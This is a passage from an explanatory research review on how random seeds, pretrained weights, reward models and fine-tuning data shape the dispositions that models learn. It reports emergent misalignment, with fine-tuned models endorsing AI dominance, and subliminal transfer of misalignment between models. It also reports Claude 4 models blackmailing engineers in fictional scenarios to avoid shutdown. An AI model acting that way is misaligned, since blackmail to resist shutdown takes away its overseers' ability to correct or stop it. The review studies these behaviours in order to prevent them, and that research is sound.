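| Case | p_s for four seeds | Average | Variance between seeds | Variance within seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but opposite preferences | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| No preferences | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One exception | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

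The first two cases have the same average, but in one every agent has a definite preference and in the other none does.

Researchers have to estimate p_s from a limited number of tests, which adds noise. With ten tests per agent, scores in the second case would have a standard deviation of 0.16 even though the agents are identical. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a fuller formula for agents tested n_r times on each of n_m maps. The variance of a run's score is

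V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/n_m + σ²(noise)/(n_m × n_r).

The middle term arises because different maps suit agents from different seeds. Adding maps shrinks the last two terms and adding repeats shrinks only the last, so neither removes the differences between seeds.

The size of each term depends on what one measures. Reveron-Fonseca compared two kinds of agent on a small maze task, with 30 seeds each. Noise accounted for 25 per cent of the variance in the gap between their final success rates, but 76 per cent of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task. Retesting the same weights changed this verdict for 8 of 30 runs.

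### A preference for colour, traced to a colour channel

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, apparently because they preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this test was flawed because the agents received such coarse images that the line was invisible in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth.

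They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, clearly visible objects and pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours in the original. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

In the first experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. The seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, so the agents did not learn from exactly the same data. Trained agents typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so the researchers could distinguish a changed preference from a lost ability. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

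Among agents that differed only in their random seed, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agents receive images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid, and the reward does not favour one over the other. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow training line, so an agent that relies on this grid chooses the line. In the red grid, only the gem resembles the training object, so an agent that relies on this grid chooses the gem.

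The background textures in the mazes differed in strength across the three grids, which could explain why so few agents preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly. Their choices in this test accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

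The choice of grid therefore explains much of the behaviour, but not all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one grid. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but about half went to the gem. They have no explanation for this.

Agreement across seeds can thus show that a bias exists without showing what it is. Most agents chose the gem over the red line, but the results with the green line showed that "prefers colour to shape" was the wrong description. The agreement also seems to have come partly from the backgrounds in the training images, which the original experiment did not vary independently.

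Some outcomes are very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave them 11 different choices between objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A strong preference across 1,000 levels is not measurement noise, although a search through so many measurements will find some flukes.

### Why grammatical rules vary from run to run

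The training data can determine both which rule models tend to learn and how much this varies between seeds. In the experiments on English questions, Qin and colleagues mixed two kinds of copied statement. Statements with a clause inside the subject encourage the hierarchical rule, and simpler statements encourage the linear rule. They trained small transformers on five mixtures, using 50 seeds for each.

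When one kind of statement dominated, most runs settled on the same rule. In more even mixtures, many runs never settled. Their accuracy on sentences where the rules disagree kept swinging up and down, though they remained perfect on familiar sentences. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving the network every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in accuracy A from one saved version to the next:

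total variation = average of |A_t − A_(t−1)|

Training lasted 300,000 steps, so a run that switched once from 0 to 100 per cent would score about 0.007. A run that jumped between 20 and 80 per cent every time would score 0.6. In all five mixtures, the stable runs ended at 0 or 100 per cent, and only unstable runs ended in between.

Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds is therefore variation over time within each run. If researchers had stopped an unstable run a few thousand steps earlier, they might have concluded that the network followed a different rule. Testing several checkpoints from late in each run would separate variation between seeds from variation over time.

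When just 1 per cent of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, networks became much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and used only copied statements that encourage the hierarchical rule. With fewer than five distinct structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences that resembled the ones they had copied. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable and the seeds disagreed. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The architecture was the same throughout, so the disagreement at 5 to 20 structures cannot mean that it favors neither rule in general.

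### Language models across seeds

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated the pretraining of the Pythia language models with new seeds. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests changed in much the same way during training across seeds, as did the grammatical information that van der Wal and colleagues could extract from the models' internal states. Two of the ten largest models were exceptions. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy fell behind. Their weight statistics looked unusual well before the accuracy dropped, but the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

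Individual answers varied more than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions.

Fine-tuned models with similar accuracy can also disagree on individual questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but any two models gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions.

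Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that the PolyPythias models assign to the next token, using five seeds per size. For models with probabilities p and q, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = sum over tokens w of p(w) × log [p(w)/q(w)],

which is zero when the two models make identical predictions. They found four phases:

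1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models become more alike as they learn how common each token is, regardless of context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they begin to use context, each in its own way, and move apart.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest end up about as different from one another as they were at the start.

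The models' predictions improved throughout training, including in the third phase, so models can all get better at a task while becoming less alike. At the end of training, models with different seeds agreed closely on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training began.

### Similar test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

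These results seem to conflict with a study of speech recognition, in which the seed had a very large effect. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model on 460 hours of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. They used six seeds and measured the word error rate, which is the number of transcription errors per 100 words. The best and worst runs differed by 0.04 points on new LibriSpeech recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so ordinary validation on LibriSpeech would have selected the worst model for Common Voice.

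All the runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only data order and dropout. The study's main measure was the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. In four matched runs without dropout, the standard deviation of this gap was 78 per cent of what it was with dropout. Data order is probably the main cause of the remaining variation, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control small differences in how graphics processors add numbers.

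They also compared the seed with a design choice, how much the model compresses the audio. With three seeds and three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85.3 per cent of the variation in the ethnic gap and compression for 8.3 per cent. For gaps by age and gender, compression accounted for about 90 per cent. The seed's influence therefore depended greatly on which gap was measured, even in the same models.

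The seed mattered less with 960 hours of more varied speech. It had a larger effect than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 of 30 with 460 hours. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one did not reduce the seed's effect.

The language-model and speech results are compatible because the training signal constrains some behaviours much more than others. Every run has to handle common words and familiar recordings well because they occur often in training, but runs have more room to differ on rare words and unfamiliar recordings. Models from different runs can also make different mistakes while having similar average accuracy. None of the PolyPythias measurements tests how a model chooses between two goals that fit the training data equally well, so their consistency is weak evidence that every run would make the same choice.

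However, runs do not always disagree on inputs far from the training data. All 100 BERT copies failed on passive sentences, though their ordinary test scores did not reveal this. A strong shared bias can make runs behave alike where the training data do not.

### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Suppose every run has the same outcome, and we want to know how common a different outcome could still be. If a different outcome has probability q, the chance that none of n independent runs produces it is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for q gives the upper limits below.

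| Runs, all with the same outcome | Highest plausible share of other outcomes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

Five runs that agree are weak evidence that a bias is nearly universal. An outcome that occurs once in 500 runs, like the rarest behaviours in the maze experiments, has about an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

If the runs disagree, the aim is to estimate how often each outcome occurs. When two outcomes are equally common, the 95 per cent margin of error on that estimate is about 31 percentage points with 10 runs and 10 points with 100 runs.

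To compare two architectures or training methods, researchers can train both with the same seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. If V is the variance of that difference, then an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap δ requires about

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

seeds, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. In Reveron-Fonseca's maze task, this came to 3 seeds for a gap of 20 points in final success, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. For the yes-or-no verdict, a 10-point gap required 93 seeds. These figures apply only to that task, but halving the gap always requires about four times as many seeds.

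An average is also a poor summary if the outcomes form separate clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random weights and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. With one mixture of data, some runs scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test because they did not learn the answer format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from random guessing. All runs of a model three times as large scored about 25 per cent or more. The larger model was also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so its size may not be the only reason.

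Zhao and colleagues used this method because training large models from scratch many times is too expensive. It only partly substitutes for full retraining because all 80 runs inherit most of their weights from a single pretraining run, so any preference that arose by chance in that run will look systematic.

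## Changing the pretrained model while keeping the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning different pretrained models on the same data tests what the pretrained weights contribute to disposition. If the resulting models' dispositions differ, the fine-tuning signal cannot be the reason. Repeating a fine-tuning run with new seeds cannot show what the weights contribute, because every run starts from the same weights.

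### Why inherited weights act as a prior

Fine-tuning usually takes small steps from the pretrained weights and stops long before it has changed most of what the network computes. Adjusting an existing feature is also usually faster than building a new one. Many developers use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference for the inherited model is often explicit. Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for the π that maximizes

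average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base),

where π_base is the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with which Fehlauer and colleagues compared seeds, and here it penalizes moving away from π_base. A large β makes the penalty weak.

To find the solution, write both terms as sums over answers and combine them. The objective becomes

−(1/β) × sum over y of π(y) × log [π(y) / (π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)))].

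Let Z be the sum of π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) over all answers, and define

π_r(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z.

The objective is then (log Z)/β − KL(π, π_r)/β. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π_r. So the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities times exp(β r). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(β r) as the likelihood. For two answers A and B,

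log [π_r(B)/π_r(A)] = log [π_base(B)/π_base(A)] + β × [r(B) − r(A)].

Suppose that the reward for B is 1 higher than the reward for A. Base model 1 gives A with probability 0.9, and base model 2 gives it with probability 0.6. These numbers are invented.

| β | Probability of B, model 1 | Probability of B, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reward) | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 23% | 64% |
| 2 | 45% | 83% |
| 3 | 69% | 93% |

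The reward overcomes model 1's preference once β exceeds log 9, or about 2.2, and model 2's once β exceeds log 1.5, or about 0.4. At β = 1, model 1 still prefers its original answer, while model 2 has switched to the one with the higher reward. The gap between the two models' probabilities widens at first, from 30 percentage points at β = 0 to 41 at β = 1, although the gap in log odds never changes. If the two answers earn the same reward, both models keep their original preferences at every β. If a base model gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can produce it.

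Actual training only approximates this solution, and much fine-tuning has no such penalty. The formula is still a useful guide to how large a reward difference must be to reverse an inherited preference.

### Reward models with inherited preferences

The reward in this formula usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. Developers start with a language model rather than random weights, and train it on pairs of answers labelled with which is better. The reward can therefore have its own prior, inherited from that language model.

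Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They recorded how each reward model ranked a list of possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had sorted these words into *agency* (individual goals, such as success and freedom) and *communion* (relationships, such as love and family).

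The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing instead, as one would expect if the rankings reflect values and not just a liking for certain words. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The Llama-based models favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups' ten highest-scoring answers, by an average of 5 to 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 to 2.33 for the Llama-based models.

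The results were less clear for a second dictionary, of moral terms. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher as answers to what the best thing is, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the models that ranked words for authority, loyalty and sanctity higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. Those three differences may have more to do with which words a model tends to rank highly for either question than with what it values.

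In an earlier study of ten leading reward models (2025), the same group found that the choice of base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens (R² = .27). This figure describes differences among those ten models, which also varied in developer and size, so it is not the share of a reward model's values that comes from pretraining. Size also differed by base model in the 2026 set, where three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

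Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same preferences further back. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions that had only been through pretraining. They also used the formula in reverse. Any model π_2 can be treated as the result of tuning another model π_1 with the reward

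r(y) = (1/β) × log [π_2(y)/π_1(y)] + a constant.

This makes it possible to ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The unweighted log ratios would depend heavily on tokens that neither model ever produces, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token. "Freedom" then scored highest on the question about the greatest thing, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion, and the gap mostly grew with size.

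The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first 4,000 steps and then stayed roughly constant. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, more data meant a smaller gap, and about 100,000 preferences removed most of it. The source of the preferences made little difference.

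That number does not hold in other cases. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and the other two remained after 100,000 preferences. In another team's reward models, a marked gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000. Those reward models were trained with an additional penalty that preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Nobody has trained the same models without the penalty, so the result does not show that 630,000 preferences are generally too few to close such a gap.

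When a developer uses such a reward model to tune a language model, inherited preferences enter through both π_base and r. Raising β weakens the influence of π_base and strengthens that of r. Suppose people are indifferent between two answers, but the reward model inherits a preference of 0.5 for one of them. This preference adds 0.5 to that answer's log odds at β = 1. At β = 4 it adds 2, which multiplies the odds by more than seven.

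These experiments cover only very short answers, though the group's earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. A preference for answering "Freedom" rather than "Love" is still very different from a goal that shapes a model's behavior.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe how such models endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics in conversations unrelated to code. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour caused by narrow harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect.

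The fine-tuning data in these experiments don't determine how the model should reply to a bored user. A model that wrote insecure code but stayed helpful everywhere else would fit the data equally well, so something other than the training signal must favour broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines two candidates: the course of fine-tuning and the model's state before it.

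First, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied only the *learning schedule*, the way the step size changes during training. If a schedule led to a better-aligned solution, some run should have a lower training loss than another run yet a clearly higher alignment score. Another language model scored alignment from 0 to 100. With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points. With 200 or more questions, it was no more than about 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. They concluded that none of the schedules had led to a meaningfully better-aligned solution.

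This test used one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same weights. The runs may all have reached essentially the same solution. The result makes it less likely that the broad misbehaviour is an accident of the schedule, but a different optimizer or an added penalty could still change the outcome.

To study the second candidate, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations (its internal values) before the harmful fine-tuning, as it processed each test question. They measured how strongly these activations pointed in each of 150 random directions, and used the measurements to predict how harmless the model's answers to that question would be after the fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in harmlessness scores. This worked with activations from either the instruction-tuned model or the purely pretrained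 one.

The figure of 20 to 50 per cent is a share of the variance between questions, not the share of the misalignment that pretraining causes. Activations also contain information about a question's topic and wording. Some questions may leave more room for a harmful answer, and a quite different language model might predict the scores just as well. For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest a related control, which is to compare the misaligned model with a pretrained model from another family.

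The correlation between a question's harmlessness score in the pretrained model and its score in the misaligned model averaged only about 0.3, which corresponds to 9 per cent of the variance. Different fine-tuning datasets produced different patterns of scores across the questions, so the data influence which questions elicit misbehaviour as well as whether it occurs.

Askin and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining data in an artificial setting. They pretrained a small transformer on tasks that each have two acceptable kinds of answer, A and B, such as naming the last or the first step of a sequence. They then trained it to give A answers in every subject area, as a stand-in for alignment. Finally, they trained it to give B answers in one area to see how far these would spread to the same task in other areas.

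On the hardest task, raising the share of the second kind in the pretraining data from 32.5 to 100 per cent increased the spread from about 7 to 15 per cent. As a share of the rate in the fine-tuned area, the spread rose from 20 to 37 per cent, so stronger learning there does not fully explain the increase. On the easiest task, the pretraining mixture hardly mattered. The network had the same design throughout, so the effect came from the pretraining data, and later alignment training did not erase it. Neither kind of answer is harmful, so the experiment is evidence about how behaviour spreads, but not about why a model that writes bad code would turn hostile.

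### The objection that the effect is brittle

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but doubt that it is robust. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. In their initial results, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

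The rapid recovery came at least partly from the training signal, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, a difference the researchers had not intended. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the realigned model could become misaligned again. Without that control, one could easily take the recovery for an inherited preference for good behaviour that the risky advice had only covered over.

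The length problem affects the claim of quick realignment more than the original effect. Rao and colleagues saw a large rise in misaligned answers when they first trained on risky advice, and Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment with several datasets, including one of human-written answers about chemistry. The measurements also deserve some caution, because Rao and colleagues used eight test questions with 50 answers each, and Zhang and colleagues' results show how misleading scores based on 24 questions can be. It seems fair to conclude that the effect exists, but that its size and persistence depend on details of the data that many studies have not controlled.

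### Data that carry a trait only for some models

The influence of the inherited weights is even harder to see in the data in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything related to the trait. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers came to prefer owls too.

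The standard explanation depends on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. Call these weights w, and suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

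η × JᵀJd,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by d. The result is η × |Jd|², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never backwards. A love of owls that is part of d can come along. If the student starts elsewhere, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to d, and the argument fails.

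Researchers disagree about how closely the teacher and student must match for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer succeeds mainly between models with a shared initialization, and traces it to a single direction in the activations. Adding this direction to the untrained student largely reproduced the trait, and removing it from the teacher largely prevented the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models need shared weights because both must link traits to patterns in the numbers in the same way. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the initialization, data order, pretraining text, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not have to share any of them.

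That study used purely pretrained models, while most earlier work used chat models, which may account for part of the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that pretraining on ordinary text gives different models similar internal structure, so they can pick up a trait from one another without a common origin. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports, though, that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model.

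Askin and colleagues separated the effects of the teacher and the data. They made each teacher by misaligning an aligned model, then trained students starting from the original aligned model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model. Students trained on the teachers' harmless-looking answers to a broad set of questions gave misaligned answers 57.6 per cent of the time. For students trained on the teachers' answers to mathematics problems, the rate was 25.6 per cent, despite their having about six times as many examples. In further tests, the kinds of question on which students misbehaved depended largely on the teacher, while the data determined how much of the misbehaviour they picked up.

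The same list of numbers can favour a love of owls in one model and be neutral in another, so the training signal depends on the model as well as the data. A researcher who believes a dataset is ambiguous between two goals therefore has to ask whether it is ambiguous for the particular model being trained.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a language model a large range of *personas*, because predicting text well requires predicting how many kinds of people and characters would speak and act. In their account, later training, or *post-training*, selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

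In Bayesian terms, pretraining supplies a prior over personas, and each training example is evidence about which persona is speaking. Suppose the prior odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning are 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to add a security flaw to code unasked. Three independent examples of such code would make the odds even, and six would make them 1,000 to 1. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the example hardly changes the odds.

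These numbers are invented, but the prediction is correct. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The account also fits a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. It could also explain why Claude Opus 4 wrote about making paperclips when researchers started its response with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal. Making paperclips is a stock goal in writing about dangerous AI, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

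Model internals also provide evidence. Wang and colleagues (2025), discussed by Marks and colleagues, found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas more systematically in three models, one each from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations for each role. The main direction along which the roles differed was very similar in the three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, close to the models' default Assistant, and bards and ghosts were at the other. They define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activations of the default Assistant and those of the other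 roles.

To test whether this direction existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from two instruction-tuned models and added it to the activations of their purely pretrained versions. This made the pretrained models more likely to continue "My job is to" by describing therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant inherits its traits mainly from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

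The direction clearly had a related meaning in the pretrained models. But the researchers had found it with the help of the finished models, so the experiment does not show that pretraining made this character especially likely. Post-training also doesn't seem to keep models consistently close to this character. In conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, all three models drifted towards the other end of the axis, where harmful answers were more common.

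### Doubts about personas

Sceptics object that the persona selection model explains results too easily after the fact. If training on insecure code had not caused broad misbehaviour, the model's supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. A reasonable reply in this case is that many of the training examples are too blatant to look like carelessness. But the general objection is still serious, because nobody has specified the prior over personas well enough to calculate how training on a new dataset should affect behaviour. Successful predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

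Zhang and colleagues describe the persona account as possibly more correlational than mechanistic, and discuss a rival explanation: fine-tuning on new data may damage earlier safety training, which brings back older behaviour without selecting a new character. One of their results fits this explanation fairly well. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones, and good chemistry answers give little reason to infer a malicious author. But damage to safety training can't fully explain the results either, because the misaligned models' scores usually differed from the pretrained model's. Both processes may be at work.

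Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. They think it could be most of it, mainly because a pretrained model can already simulate agents with many different goals, and the inductive bias of deep learning probably favours adapting existing mechanisms over building new ones. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Small language models reuse the structure of statements when they learn to form questions, which makes the argument more plausible, but no experiment has measured how strong this bias is for goals.

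However, reinforcement learning from random weights has produced expert chess and Go players that pursue a goal without any persona to draw on. As developers do more reinforcement learning on language models, it could build similar goal-directed behaviour into them, including reward-seeking.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that it would get a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its pretrained counterpart, tested on many versions of the message, usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore introduced a preference that affects text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This could mean that something beyond the Assistant has preferences,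 or that the Assistant's own preferences leak into other text. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the question.

### Pretraining data or architecture

Replacing Llama with Gemma changes the pretraining text, architecture, tokenizer, size and random seed. Christian and colleagues' controlled runs therefore show that the starting model matters, but not which of these differences is responsible. The seed is an unlikely explanation, because the same difference appeared across many models in both families. Architecture could still explain it, because models in a family largely share the same one.

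A more general argument does point to the data. An untrained network's random weights treat all tokens alike on average, including "love" and "freedom", so whatever makes Gemma favour one and Llama the other must have come from text at some stage. Architecture could still affect how strongly a model picks up such a preference, or how well the preference survives fine-tuning.

To test the effect of data directly, researchers have to hold the architecture fixed, as Askin and colleagues did with their artificial tasks. Tice and colleagues (2026) did something similar with ordinary language. Including more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems in the pretraining text made the assistant behave worse after post-training, and including more descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. Developers can add such documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

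There is no comparable evidence about architecture. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied it, but tested whether a trait can pass between architectures, not which traits an architecture favours. To separate the effects of architecture and pretraining text, researchers could pretrain two architectures on each of two collections of text, with several seeds for every combination, and give all the models identical fine-tuning. They could then measure the effect of each factor by comparing models that differ in that factor and share the other. If the effect of the text depended on the architecture, as the effect of weight decay depends on depth in the parentheses experiments, they would need to report the effect of each factor separately for each value of the other.

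## Measuring how much contrary data overturns an inherited preference

Replacing the pretrained model shows that inherited preferences exist, but not how strong they are. Researchers can measure their strength by finding how much contrary data it takes to reverse them. For two reward models, about 100,000 ordinary preferences removed most of an inherited difference, but nobody had chosen those preferences to oppose it. A *dose test* uses examples that do:

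1. Train a model to prefer one of two rules.
2. Fine-tune a copy on ambiguous data, then measure which rule it follows when the two disagree.
3. Fine-tune more copies on the same number of examples, replacing a growing share with conflicting examples that follow the other rule.
4. Find the share at which the model's behaviour changes sides.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a control model that never learned the preference.

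Ambiguous examples don't change the odds in the formula, so any difference between steps 2 and 3 should come from the conflicting examples. The control model shows how much the same examples change a model without the preference. Langosco and colleagues in effect tested one amount of conflicting data when they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels, but their agents had no earlier training to overcome.

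### Why developers use midtraining

Midtraining is a convenient stage for giving a model a preference. In *alignment midtraining*, developers continue pretraining on documents that describe how an AI system should behave, such as articles, manuals and stories. They hope these documents will influence what the model learns from later training, including how it behaves in situations the later training doesn't cover.

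Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In other situations, the models fell back on what they had learned to expect of an AI in pretraining, probably in part from science fiction. Midtraining on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

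Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how far the effect of training on documents about AI behaviour survives fine-tuning. They gave models with 6.9 billion parameters choices between an aligned and a misaligned action. When about 1 per cent of the training text described AIs behaving well in similar situations, the models chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent without these documents. After identical fine-tuning, the rates were 9 per cent with the documents and 34 per cent without them. Adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of training before fine-tuning, produced most of the benefit.

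OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Documents about good and bad AI behaviour still had opposite effects on questions like those of Tice and colleagues. But the two kinds of document led to similar scores in most chat tests, and average scores did not differ significantly in tests where the model acted as an agent.

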